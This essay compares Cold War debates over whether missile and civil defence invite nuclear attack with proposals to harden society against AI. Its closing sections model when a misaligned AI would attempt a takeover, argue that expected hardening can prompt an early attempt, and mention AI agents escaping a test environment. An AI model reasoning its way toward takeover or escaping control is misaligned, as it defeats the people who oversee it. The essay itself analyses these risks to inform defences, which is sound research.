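# Does Protection Invite Danger? Nuclear Defence Arguments and Hardening Society Against AI

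## What is the claim that protection invites attack, and what is AI hardening?

During the Cold War, some strategists and officials argued that a country could make nuclear war more likely by protecting itself with missile defence (radars and interceptor rockets meant to shoot down incoming warheads) or civil defence (such as shelters and evacuation plans). They said a leader who expected the country to survive a war would run more risk of one, and a rival that saw the interceptors being built might decide to strike while it still could. Some people who work on artificial intelligence now want to harden society, for instance by securing its software and its defences against disease, so that a dangerous AI system could do less damage. This raises a similar worry, that companies would then build and release more dangerous systems because the damage would look bearable.

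### Deterrence and the ABM Treaty

Deterring an attack means convincing the attacker that it isn't worth making. Deterrence by denial does this by making the attack likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation. Nuclear strategy has relied mostly on punishment, because nobody knew how to stop a large missile attack. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech given in San Francisco, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967) described the cornerstone of American policy as an "assured-destruction capability", a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, even after absorbing a surprise attack.

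McNamara explained that a first strike normally implies eliminating the other side's retaliatory forces, not merely firing first. A second strike is the reply by whatever forces survive. The United States had therefore put much of its arsenal where an attacker could not easily reach it. McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers underground, 41 submarines carrying 656 launchers, most of them under the sea at any moment, and about 600 bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of these would have destroyed over a third of the Soviet Union's people and half its industry. The United States could have lost four-fifths of its alert weapons, whether to a surprise attack or to Soviet interceptors, and still have carried out the threat.

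When both sides have such forces, each can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Strategists call this mutual vulnerability, and they claimed it produced first-strike stability, in which neither side sees the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis, so neither has to hurry. By this reasoning, a missile submarine that nobody can find is reassuring because its owner can safely wait, while a shield over the cities is alarming because it weakens the other side's reply. Time's *Upsetting a Delicate Balance* summed up the doctrine as holding that offence was good and defence bad, though this seemed "perverse and paradoxical".

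McNamara had a second objection, which was about waste. Historians at the US Department of State describe the dispute over Nike-X, the missile defence that the Pentagon was then considering. McNamara held that the Soviet Union would simply add enough offensive weapons to overwhelm it, and that the United States would end up spending many more billions of dollars for no real gain in protection. The US Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) has the phrase for this that stuck, the "action-reaction phenomenon". (As the title suggests, McNamara used the same speech to announce an American missile defence anyway, though a light one.)

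Five years later the two governments wrote this reasoning into law. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, in Moscow that May. Each side agreed not to defend its national territory against ballistic missiles or prepare a base for such a defence. Each could keep two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. The parties stated in the preamble that limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms and would lower the risk of nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* explains that without a defence to overcome, neither side needed more missiles, and that since each remained exposed to even a fairly small force, neither could attack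 first without inviting its own destruction.

The treaty banned interceptors at sea, in the air, in space and on mobile launchers. It allowed new early-warning radars only at the edges of each country, facing outward. The US Department of State (1972) explained to Nixon that this was to keep the radars from contributing to a defence of the interior. The defence that remained was close to symbolic, because even if each of 100 interceptors had stopped one warhead, the alert force that McNamara described in 1967 would still have had some 2,100 left. The United States shut down its one site, in North Dakota, within months of activating it in 1975, because it cost too much for the little protection it gave. In 2002 the United States left the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, President George W. Bush had argued that relations with Russia no longer needed to be governed by the threat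 of mutual destruction, and that the treaty stood in the way of defences against terrorists and "rogue" states.

### The argument in five premises

McNamara did not set the case out as a numbered argument, and neither did the treaty's negotiators. But the critics' reasons, taken together, come down to five premises:

1. Fear of harm restrains an actor from dangerous actions.
2. Protection reduces the harm that the actor would suffer.
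3. The protected actor therefore takes more risk.
4. An adversary sees this, or expects it, and reacts in a dangerous way of its own.
5. The added danger exceeds the protection.

Restraint is the gap between how much risk an actor takes and how much it would take if harm were no concern. If an actor has no restraint to begin with, protection cannot reduce it. Emboldenment occurs when protection leads the protected side to act more boldly. The political scientist Robert Powell later built a formal model of it. Provocation is the other side's fearful reaction.

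The literature often discusses emboldenment and provocation together, but either can happen without the other. A government might build shelters with no aggressive purpose and still frighten its neighbour. Thucydides describes how the Athenians, after the Persian wars, took great pains to hide from Sparta that they were rebuilding their city walls, even though walls are defensive. A leader might also grow bolder without the adversary noticing in time to respond.

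The fifth premise, which people most easily skip, is a claim about quantities. Expected harm is roughly the chance of a war multiplied by the harm it would cause. If a defence would halve the deaths, the country is better off with it as long as war becomes less than twice as likely. Showing that protection makes leaders somewhat bolder, or rivals somewhat more nervous, therefore does not prove that it increases expected harm.

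McNamara's point about waste is in some tension with the rest of the argument. If the Soviet Union builds enough missiles to cancel the defence, a war would do about as much harm as before, so the second premise fails and a well-informed leader has no new reason to be bold. The defence could then embolden only a leader who overestimated it, which is plausible, or one who acted before the Soviet Union caught up. Leaders decide what risks to take based on how much protection they believe they have, so an overconfident leader might take more risks even though a war would kill about as many people as before.

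Defenders of protection answered that it is better to save lives than to avenge them, as President Reagan (1983) put it in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* when he started a research programme on missile defence. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* added that civil defence would save tens of millions of Americans and help to deter an attack. Defenders also doubted that vulnerability keeps the peace. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022), an American research group, still raises this doubt about China and argues that the doctrine assumes every rational leader will be cautious.

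But Reagan and the Heritage Foundation both accepted part of the critics' argument. Reagan granted that defences paired with offensive weapons can look like part of an aggressive policy. The Heritage Foundation feared that a Soviet lead in civil defence could persuade the Kremlin that it could strike the United States and survive the reply. This is emboldenment, with the Soviet Union as the protected party. The Foundation thought war would be less likely if both countries had about the same level of civil defence. So the two camps agreed, more than their rhetoric suggests, that protection can change how much risk a government takes. They disagreed about who would be protected, how evenly, and whether the lives saved were worth the danger.

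### What hardening means for AI

Hardening covers measures outside an AI system that make it more difficult for the system to harm society, such as secure software, pandemic defences and backup infrastructure. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is not hardening, because it changes the model itself.

The most careful account of the idea goes by another name. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, speak of adaptation, on the pattern of climate policy, where cutting emissions is one task and adjusting society to a warmer climate is another. They trace harm from AI along a chain. Someone develops a capability; it spreads to users; somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm; a first harmful event follows; and that event has wider effects. Governments and companies can step in early, by influencing what developers build and who gets access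 to it. Adaptation comes later in the chain, and Bernardi and colleagues divide it into three kinds:

- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use more difficult or more costly.
- **Defence** takes the use as given and reduces the first harm.
- **Remedy** takes the first harm as given and limits what comes of it.

Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are messages tailored to trick particular employees into giving access to a company's files. The company can keep its staff's contact details hard to find (avoidance). It can train staff to spot the emails and let only a few employees open the most sensitive files (defence). It can also leave false documents on its servers so that what the criminal steals is worth less (remedy).

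The same scheme applies to larger dangers. Bernardi and colleagues suggest defending against cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals by using AI to detect and patch software flaws. Pandemics are not among their worked cases, but a matching avoidance measure would be for companies that make DNA to order to refuse requests for dangerous viral sequences. They also consider loss of control, meaning a gradual handover of important decisions to AI systems that nobody effectively oversees. One of their remedies is for government agencies to remove a harmful AI decision-maker from its role, much as antitrust agencies undo corporate decisions that hurt consumers. They also propose large investments in making AI systems act as people wish, which is not hardening because it is work on the systems themselves.

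Bernardi and colleagues note that avoidance can work by keeping resources out of an attacker's reach or by threatening penalties, which correspond to the military concepts of deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Some hardening is therefore a form of deterrence, and it will work only on an adversary that can be deterred. Much of the rest, such as a hospital generator, helps regardless of what the adversary thinks.

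Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling AI itself gets more difficult as the technology spreads. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, some 29 organisations had trained 56 models, each with more computing power than GPT-3. Some developers release models without safeguards, users can strip safeguards out cheaply, and thieves can steal models. Controls on capabilities also get in the way of good uses. For example, a model with no knowledge of virology is less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists.

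In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, and called resilience "the most neglected component today" of the defences against AI risk, one that "must become central". They see alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as only one part of a broad portfolio. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection beyond aligning the models or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They also complain that some of the AI industry's strongest critics focus on slowing the technology and neglect everything downstream of it.

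Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm while "holding fixed" which AI capabilities exist and how far they spread. The old nuclear objection can be raised against the assumption that these stay fixed. The assumption is reasonable in a definition but may be wrong as a forecast, since developers who see a better-protected society may build and release more. Bernardi and colleagues partly welcome this, and count it as an advantage of adaptation that it could make the open release of models safer. But they also warn in an appendix that successful adaptation should not leave AI developers free to make risky deployment decisions. They do not say what would prevent this.

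### Borrowing from nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and sorted them into four areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Protecting the public from attack is not one of these areas. The closest work is a model by Stafford and colleagues in which, according to Hatz's summary, spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

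Critics of the analogy point out that AI is software with uses across the whole economy, that private companies lead its development, and that inspectors can count warheads or weigh uranium far more easily than they can monitor code. Hatz accepts these differences but denies that they make the comparison useless. Nuclear history supplies concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues rework mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The comparison also makes bold proposals easier to discuss. Finally, it offers warnings, and for these the differences can be more useful than the similarities, because it helps to know when a policy worked for a reason that no longer applies. Many of the works in the review consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and much of what they learn comes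 from asking why inspections designed for nuclear material would work poorly for software.

The argument against protection deserves the same treatment, because three things change when it is applied to AI instead of missiles. The first is the adversary. In the Cold War it was a government that could lose its cities, while in the AI case it may be a misaligned AI, a system pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend, which may or may not respond to threats. The second is the actor that protection might embolden. In the Cold War this was a national leader whose own country would be devastated, whereas a company developing AI might bear only a small share of the damage it caused. The third is the source of harm. Nuclear strategists worried mainly about deliberate attacks, but an AI catastrophe may begin as an accident, with no adversary to deter.

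## How can a defence make nuclear war more likely?

The critics' five premises mix together two ways a defence could lead to nuclear war. It could embolden the government it protects, or it could provoke that government's rival. Analysts modelled the two separately, and their models give conflicting results on whether a rival would back off or hurry to attack when its opponent gains a defence.

### Emboldenment and the contest of resolve

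When two countries can each destroy the other, neither has much reason to believe the other's threat of all-out war, because carrying it out would be national suicide. The economist Thomas Schelling's solution was what he called "threats that leave something to chance". A government can't credibly promise to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute, but it can credibly enter a confrontation that might get out of hand, and stay in it. Both sides run the same risk, and the crisis becomes a test of which will tolerate more of it. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A Soviet officer in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, which convinced President Kennedy that the situation was too dangerous to let continue.

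Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, built a model of such contests and then gave one side a missile defence. The United States confronts a small nuclear-armed state over some regional dispute and can stay out or intervene. If it intervenes, the small state can back down or resist. If neither gives way, the risk of a nuclear strike climbs for as long as both hold on, until one of them quits or events run out of control. Four quantities matter for the defended side:

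- *w* is the value of prevailing.
- *s* is the cost of submitting.
- *d* is the cost of disaster, meaning a nuclear strike after events run out of control.
- *e* is the effectiveness of the defence, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

Suppose first that there is no defence, and that a state could be sure of prevailing if it ran a risk *r* of disaster. Its expected payoff would be *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*, while submitting would give it −*s*. It should run the risk as long as the first number is at least as large as the second. Solving for *r* gives the highest risk that it would run in order to prevail, which Powell calls its resolve:

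R = (w + s) / (w + d)

Resolve goes up when the state cares more about winning or about not losing, and goes down when disaster would be worse. A defence doesn't change what the dispute is worth, but it cuts the expected cost of disaster from *d* to (1 − *e*)*d*. The state then behaves as if it had a higher resolve, its effective resolve:

R(e) = (w + s) / (w + (1 − e)d)

Take *w* = *s* = 1 and *d* = 18, so that disaster is eighteen times as bad as giving in. (These numbers are only for illustration and aren't Powell's.)

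| Effectiveness of the defence | Expected cost of disaster | Highest risk the state would run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 71% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | any risk |

With no defence, the state will accept a risk of attack of up to about 11% rather than submit. A defence that is 50% effective raises that limit by less than ten percentage points, but improving it from 50% to 90% raises the limit by more than fifty. Once the defence is about 94% effective, the state expects less harm from an attack than from submitting, so it would rather face a certain attack than give in.

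A state normally runs much less risk than its resolve would allow. Resolve is the most risk it would accept if it were sure to win, and in a real crisis it can't be sure, because the other side may hold out longer. Powell compares the contest to an auction in which both bidders pay the losing bid. In one example, each side thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10%, and a state whose own resolve is 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%. So the table shows how a defence changes a state's willingness to run risks, but the chance of an attack also depends on the opponent.

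### Why the chance of an attack rises before it falls

In Powell's model, crises don't happen when both sides know which is more resolute. The less resolute side knows that it would lose, and that raising the risk of war would be dangerous even if it later backed down, so it gives way at the start. Crises happen when the balance of resolve is unclear and each side thinks the other will probably back down first.

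Advocates of missile defence usually have in mind an opponent that is small but more willing to run risks than the United States. In Powell's calculations for this case, the United States is 90% confident that the small state would accept a risk of at least 10%, while the small state sees an even chance that the United States would accept a risk of no more than 10%. With no defence, the United States mostly stays out or doesn't push very hard, and the chance of a nuclear attack is low. As the defence improves, the United States becomes more willing to intervene and to hold on. Either side might now be the more resolute, and the chance of an attack rises. With an extremely good defence, the United States is clearly the more resolute, so the small state backs down and the chance of an attack falls.

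Powell finds, however, that the defence has to be "virtually flawless" before an attack becomes less likely than it would be with no defence. The tougher the opponent seems, the better the defence must be before the risk of attack starts to fall. Powell cites a reported design requirement that the system be 95% effective against a small attack. He also cites former Secretary of Defense William Perry's estimate that it could reach 80 to 90% on the test range within a few years but would do much worse in actual use.

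An attack that the defence stops does no harm, so the chance of an attack matters less than the chance of a warhead arriving, which is the chance of an attack multiplied by 1 − *e*. A defence that is 90% effective lets through one attack in ten, so it leaves the country more exposed only if it makes attacks more than ten times as likely. An increase that large can be possible because the chance of an attack starts out small, as an undefended United States avoids most of these confrontations. Powell finds that the chance of a nuclear weapon striking the United States also rises at first, peaks when the defence is very good, and then declines.

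In Powell's model, the risk of nuclear war rises even though the defence works and the leader knows how well it works, because the leader uses some of the protection to press harder. The leader doesn't have to make a mistake, such as overrating a defence that the enemy has already offset. Similarly, a driver with better brakes can choose to arrive sooner instead of more safely, and may be right to, depending on how much the driver values arriving sooner.

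Powell's model complicates the fifth premise, that the added danger exceeds the protection. In the model, the defence raises the chance of a nuclear strike on American soil, but on balance it also raises the expected payoff to the United States, because the country gets its way more often. The critics are therefore right over most of the range if we count only nuclear strikes, but wrong, at least in this model, if we count everything the government wants. Which count to use depends on whether winning a regional confrontation is worth a somewhat higher chance of losing a city, and the city's residents may weigh this differently from their government.

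The model has limits that restrict how widely its result applies. Powell calls the parameter values only suggestive. The opponent's arsenal is fixed, so it can't build more missiles in reply. The increase in risk also comes from a case in which the opponent starts out clearly more resolute. By the same logic, a defence for a side that was already clearly more resolute would make the balance of resolve even clearer, and might lower the risk from the start. Powell also finds that a middling defence has very little effect on the decisions to intervene and to resist. Even with a good defence, the United States would generally not dare to overthrow a nuclear-armed regime, because a regime fighting for its survival will run more risk than a distant power trying to depose it.

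### Provocation and the fear of going second

In Powell's model, the opponent responds to the defence by becoming more cautious. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, worried that the opponent would become less cautious. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compared how a superpower would fare if it struck first with how it might fare if it waited and risked being struck first. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, explains the reasoning in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008). The usual test of deterrence was whether a nuclear war would leave the Soviet Union worse off than peace, which it plainly would. But in a deep crisis, a leader may no longer believe that peace is possible. The choice is then between striking first and probably being struck, and both sides face it at once.

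To compare these, Kent needed a measure of cost. He took the share of a country's "value" (its people, industry, leadership and some of its armed forces) that the war would destroy, and added a smaller penalty for whatever the enemy kept:

Cost = own damage + 0.3 × (1 − enemy's damage)

If each side loses 70% of what it values, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. Kent chose the weight of 0.3, and others could choose differently. The cost of a war in this scheme is never negative, so neither side can do better by fighting than by staying at peace.

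Kent treated the expected cost of waiting as the cost of going second multiplied by the probability of an enemy attack. Striking first therefore has the lower expected cost once that probability exceeds the cost of going first divided by the cost of going second. If going first had a cost of 0.76 and going second a cost of 0.80, a leader would have to be 95% sure of an attack before a first strike made sense. Now suppose that a country could go first, destroy 80% of what the enemy valued and escape all damage, at a cost of 0.06, and that going second would have a cost of 0.60. Its leader would then need to be only 10% sure. Kent's index of first-strike stability multiplies this ratio of costs for one side by the same ratio for the other. An index of one means that neither side gains anything by going first, and an index of zero means that at least one side could start a war at no cost to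 itself.

For the forces that existed in the late 1980s, with no nationwide defences, the analysis was reassuring. Kent and colleagues found no undue instability. Each side had enough weapons that could survive an attack, and striking first would have spared neither of them much. (They added that merely cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it, since it mattered more what kinds of weapons remained and how exposed they were.)

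A defence could upset this even if it was much too weak to stop a full attack. A country that strikes first destroys some of the enemy's missiles on the ground, so its defence faces only the rest. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a report for the US Congress, calls this a "ragged" retaliation. Kent worked through an example with imaginary but roughly realistic forces. The United States has 5,000 missile warheads, 2,000 in silos and 3,000 at sea. The Soviet Union has 7,000, nearly all in silos, and it has many more that are accurate enough to destroy a silo. Each side can shoot down 3,800 warheads.

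| | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads fired at the other side's silos | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Warheads that get past the defence | 1,200 | 0 |
| Warheads left for retaliation | 3,800 | 7,000 |
| Retaliating warheads that get through | 0 | 3,200 |

If the United States fired all 5,000 of its warheads at the Soviet Union, 1,200 would get through, but if the Soviet Union struck first, no American warheads would get through in response. Kent called this conditional survival because the country survives only if it starts the war. The two defences in the example are equally good. The danger comes from combining them with weapons that can destroy silos and with silos that are open to attack.

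A defence can make nuclear war more likely by making the other side fear an attack. A country facing a well-defended opponent has to consider what that opponent might do in a crisis, and stated intentions offer little reassurance. The Office of Technology Assessment considered what might happen if American defences were substantially better than Soviet ones. Soviet leaders might fear that the United States could strike first and then intercept nearly every missile that survived. They might therefore attack early, either to reduce the damage they would eventually suffer or to use up the American defences while the Soviet Union still had missiles left to threaten with. This could happen even if the United States had no aggressive plans. The office added that an American advantage in defences should help stability if Soviet leaders could be persuaded that there were no such plans, but persuading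 them would be difficult.

Once the Americans realise that the Soviet Union is tempted to strike early, they have a reason to strike early too. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Jervis explains that when moving first is a large advantage and war looks likely, even a peaceful state could rationally attack, because it believes it will otherwise be attacked. The steps a state takes to protect itself can then make war more likely, since the adversary sees them as a sign that war is coming. Jervis says the outbreak of the First World War seemed the obvious example, though early writers on arms control seldom mentioned it and the history is fiercely disputed.

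As with emboldenment, the danger is greatest at intermediate levels of defence. Kent calculated his index for many combinations of American and Soviet defences, using forces of about 1989. The index was fairly high with no defences, and high again when both sides had very strong ones, because a war would then do little damage whoever started it. It was even fairly high when only one side had a strong defence. That side would be safe whether it went first or second, and the other would suffer badly either way, so neither gained by striking first. The index fell in between, in what Kent called a "sinkhole", where each side could substantially limit the damage to itself by striking first. This was roughly where the United States could stop 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet Union 2,000 to 5,000. When Kent showed the chart to a senior official of the organisation running President Reagan's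 missile defence programme, the official pointed near the middle of the sinkhole and said that was where they wanted to be.

Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences by either superpower would generally erode stability if they competed with the other's missiles. They thought a lower level of defence might handle attacks by third countries and accidental launches without eroding stability, but the first phase of the American plan seemed to exceed that level.

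What a country defends also matters. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, interceptors that can protect only missile silos are relatively stabilising, because they help the missiles survive to retaliate and leave the cities exposed. Interceptors that protect only cities are relatively destabilising, because they leave the missiles as tempting targets and give their owner a reason to fire the missiles before losing them. Systems that could do either job are troublesome because the other side can't know in advance how their owner will use them.

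Kent's index measures only the incentives that come from the weapons themselves. It leaves out panic, false information and misread intentions, which he thought belonged to the wider subject of crisis stability and could not be put into numbers. A high index therefore means that the weapons aren't adding to the pressure in a crisis, but the crisis could still be dangerous. Neither superpower ever built the large defences in these calculations, so the sinkhole is a deduction about what sensible leaders would be tempted to do.

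### Would the rival back off or hurry?

The two models give opposite answers about the rival, and both can be right, depending on the circumstances. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) studied a simple bargaining game. They found that when the losses from conflict are small and moving first is a large advantage, tougher behaviour by one side gives the other more reason to be tough (strategic complements). Otherwise, it gives the other side a reason to hold back (strategic substitutes). They also found, as Powell did, that the probability of conflict doesn't steadily rise or fall as the losses from conflict increase.

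This suggests that the two models fit different situations. A small state with a few missiles can't disarm the United States, so it has little to gain from striking first, and Powell's model of a rival that backs off is plausible. That model is incomplete, though, because it gives neither side the option of deliberately launching its missiles. Two superpowers with thousands of accurate warheads aimed at each other's silos are closer to the RAND model. In both cases a defence makes war less damaging for its owner, but it makes striking early worthwhile only if a first strike can also destroy many of the missiles that would be fired in return.

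### The case for protection

Supporters of missile defence replied that vulnerability has its own dangers. Donald Rumsfeld, who became Secretary of Defense in 2001, argued that deliberately leaving the United States vulnerable would let rogue states use nuclear blackmail to keep it from stopping aggression. Walter Slocombe had made a similar case as a Clinton administration official. Powell, who quotes both, shows that they had a point. In the model, an undefended United States is more likely to stay out when it faces a tougher nuclear opponent, and the opponent does better as a result.

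So the boldness that critics feared was, to a large extent, what Rumsfeld was asking for. The two sides could accept the same curve and still disagree about whether the protected country should press harder, which depends on the rival. Jervis describes two theories of how wars start. In one, frightened states arm against each other until somebody attacks, as in the usual story of 1914. In the other, an aggressive state attacks because nobody has threatened it convincingly, as in 1939. On the second theory, a country should want to protect its population, because others are more likely to believe its threats if it can carry them out with bearable losses. Neither theory is wrong in general, and a government that misjudges its rival could pick the wrong one.

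Ellis (2025), in *Re-examining National Missile Defense Strategy*, applies the second theory to China. She argues that China and Russia have more at stake than the United States does in places such as Taiwan and Ukraine, and that the American policy of remaining vulnerable, which was meant to preserve stability, has produced instability by encouraging them to use nuclear threats there. She also points out that China has expanded its arsenal far faster than America's modest defences could explain. This is a fair objection to the idea that a country can persuade its rivals to show restraint by leaving itself undefended. But it doesn't establish that vulnerability caused the expansion, and Ellis grants that outsiders don't understand China's nuclear reasoning well.

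Ellis considers a complete shield unrealistic and asks only for enough protection to make adversaries doubt that their threats would work. The older models give reason for caution about this, because the sinkhole in the RAND calculations occurs at partial protection, and Powell's curve is still rising there. An advocate could answer that a mediocre defence barely changes anyone's decisions in Powell's model, but a defence with so little effect wouldn't do much against blackmail either.

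In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against missiles from major powers as well as rogue states, a project later named Golden Dome. That May, China and Russia called it destabilising in a joint statement. The debate over it in 2025 and 2026 has mostly repeated these positions. Supporters say, as Ellis does, that a vulnerable country invites coercion. Opponents say that a protected America would frighten its rivals into building more missiles or, in a crisis, into using them early. The fear of early use combines the two mechanisms. As Ellis describes the opponents' reasoning, a rival might strike because it expects protection to make the United States confident enough to start a nuclear war. This could happen even if protection didn't make the United States any bolder.

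In *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Glaser and Fetter (2001) assessed missile defence separately for each possible opponent. They rejected a full-scale defence against Russia or China because it would probably not work and would do great political harm. China then had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, so even a small system threatened its ability to retaliate. Glaser and Fetter expected China to build more missiles, and thought American leaders should see this as a reasonable precaution, not as a sign of hostility.

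Glaser and Fetter found the arguments for and against a limited defence more evenly balanced when the threat came from rogue states. The threat of retaliation would probably deter these states, but not certainly, and a defence might reduce the damage if deterrence failed. The system would cost $60 billion, less than 2% of the defence budget during the years the United States was building it, which is not an unusual price for insurance against an unlikely disaster. But they doubted that it would restore much freedom of action, because leaders would remain unsure how well it worked and would still worry about their cities. Russia might also react to it in ways that made an accidental launch more likely. On balance, they judged the expected benefit of an effective limited defence to be small and possibly negative.

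Glaser and Fetter also looked for ways to keep the benefit of a defence without provoking a rival. One was to place interceptors near the rogue state, on land or at sea, where they could hit its missiles soon after launch but could not reach missiles rising from the middle of Russia. On this view, how provocative a defence is depends on its design. The approach works only to the extent that the rival can see what the system cannot do, and they expected all three countries to exaggerate the threat from the others' policies.

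### The conditions of the argument

Both mechanisms require the same three conditions. The first is an opponent that bases its decisions on what it expects the other side to do. Powell's small state decides whether to resist based on what it expects from the United States, and Kent's Soviet leader compares the likely consequences of striking with those of waiting. An opponent that ignored such expectations couldn't be frightened into striking early, and there would be nothing to gain by outlasting it in a crisis.

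The defence must also be visible to the protected leader it is said to embolden, or to the rival it is said to provoke. A defence that looked impressive could alarm the rival even if it didn't work.

Finally, someone must choose to attack, or risk disaster for gain. In the RAND calculus, a leader orders the strike. In Powell's model, the disaster may be an accident, like the shooting down of the U-2, but it happens because two governments prolonged a crisis that each hoped to win. If a technical fault launched a missile when no dispute was under way, a defence that stopped it would save lives, and it would not have made the fault more likely by tempting a leader to press harder.

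## Can a misaligned AI be deterred or provoked like a rival state?

Threats could deter Soviet leaders, and a new defence could provoke them, because they had something to lose and formed beliefs about what Washington might do next. A misaligned AI may differ from them in both respects. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) say an AI can be in strategic conflict with people only if its goals clash with theirs, it can predict their decisions and plan around them, and it has at least moderate power. They call a system low-power if people can reliably control it however badly its goals conflict with theirs, and high-power if it could reliably overpower humanity. A moderate-power system has some chance of escaping control but runs a real risk by trying.

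Deterrence is useful only for moderate-power systems, since low-power systems don't need to be deterred and high-power ones can't be. Salib and Goldstein count present-day systems as low-power, giving the example of GPT-4, which its owner could switch off at once. This may already slightly understate the power of current systems, because in July 2026, the month after their article came out, AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company.

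### Denial without a balance to upset

Hardening works on a misaligned AI mainly by denial. If hospitals have generators and water companies can run their pumps by hand, an attack on the power grid achieves less, and an AI that knows this may decide that the attack isn't worth making.

Peace between people and AI systems doesn't depend on mutual threats of retaliation, as it did between the superpowers. Developers regularly retrain and retire their models, and fear of retaliation doesn't stop them. Patching a hospital's software therefore doesn't remove a second-strike capability or upset a balance of deterrence.

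A possible exception is an AI system so entangled with banking or electricity that nobody dared to turn it off. It would have something like a retaliatory force, which backup infrastructure would take away. Salib and Goldstein cite a RAND report by Michael Vermeer arguing that stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down the global internet. A society that could survive such a shutdown would be more willing to order one. That resilience is good for people, but to the AI it would look like the shield that the nuclear critics worried about.

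### When is a takeover attempt worthwhile?

A simple decision rule helps to separate the ways in which hardening could affect an AI. It is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would reason like this. Suppose that the AI attempts a takeover if

pV + (1 − p)F > W

where *p* is the chance of success, and *V*, *F* and *W* are the values to the AI of succeeding, failing and waiting. Solving for *p* gives the lowest chance of success at which waiting is no better than trying:

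p* = (W − F) / (V − F)

If *V* = 100, *F* = 0 and *W* = 20, the threshold *p*\* is 0.2, so the AI will make the attempt if its chance of success is above 0.2. Hardening that cuts this chance from 0.3 to 0.1 stops the attempt, because trying is then worth 10 and waiting is worth 20.

Punishment would work by making failure worse for the AI. If people could lower *F* from 0 to −20, for example, the threshold would rise from 20% to 33%. Salib and Goldstein doubt that people can do this, because an AI that resists its owners and loses already expects them to shut it down or rewrite its goals, and a fine or criminal penalty would add nothing to that. Economists make the same point about capital punishment, which leaves no heavier penalty for a further crime.

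So *F* probably can't be changed, and deterrence has to rely on a low *p* or a high *W*. The amount of hardening needed depends heavily on *W*. An AI that expects its owners to replace it next week has almost nothing to lose, and if *W* is 1, a 2% chance of success is enough to tempt it. Only a nearly perfect defence would deter it. If the AI is already getting most of what it wants and *W* is 80, even a 75% chance of success wouldn't tempt it.

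### The closing window

Hardening can still provoke an attempt by lowering *W*, the value of waiting. Suppose waiting is worth 20 because the AI expects a one-in-five chance of taking over later. It then learns that governments will soon secure their networks and laboratories, which will cut that later chance to one in twenty. *W* falls to 5 and the threshold falls to 0.05. An attempt with a 10% chance of success, which wasn't worth making before, is now worth twice as much as waiting.

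| Situation | Chance of success now | Value of waiting | Threshold | Does the AI try? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 0.3 | 20 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Some hardening, no more expected | 0.1 | 20 | 0.2 | No |
| Some hardening, much more expected | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 | Yes |

This resembles pre-emption between states, but the motive is different. In RAND's first-strike calculus, a leader hurries because the enemy may be about to strike. The AI in the table doesn't have to expect any attack, only worse odds later. (Scholars of war usually call this a preventive motive, as when a declining power fights a rising one before the gap closes.)

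An AI that is waiting for a chance to take over is also harder to reassure than a rival state. Glaser and Fetter suggested placing interceptors where they couldn't reach Russia's missiles, which could work because Russia might have been content to keep its deterrent. But even an air filter reduces the AI's chance of taking over, and that chance is what it stands to lose.

But this kind of provocation does less harm than it seems to. The AI was waiting because it expected its chance of success to rise from 10% to 20%. Hardening makes it attack early, at 10%, which halves the chance of a takeover. If *W* had come from something peaceful, such as being allowed to keep running and pursue some of its goals, securing the networks wouldn't have lowered *W*, and the AI would have had no new reason to attack.

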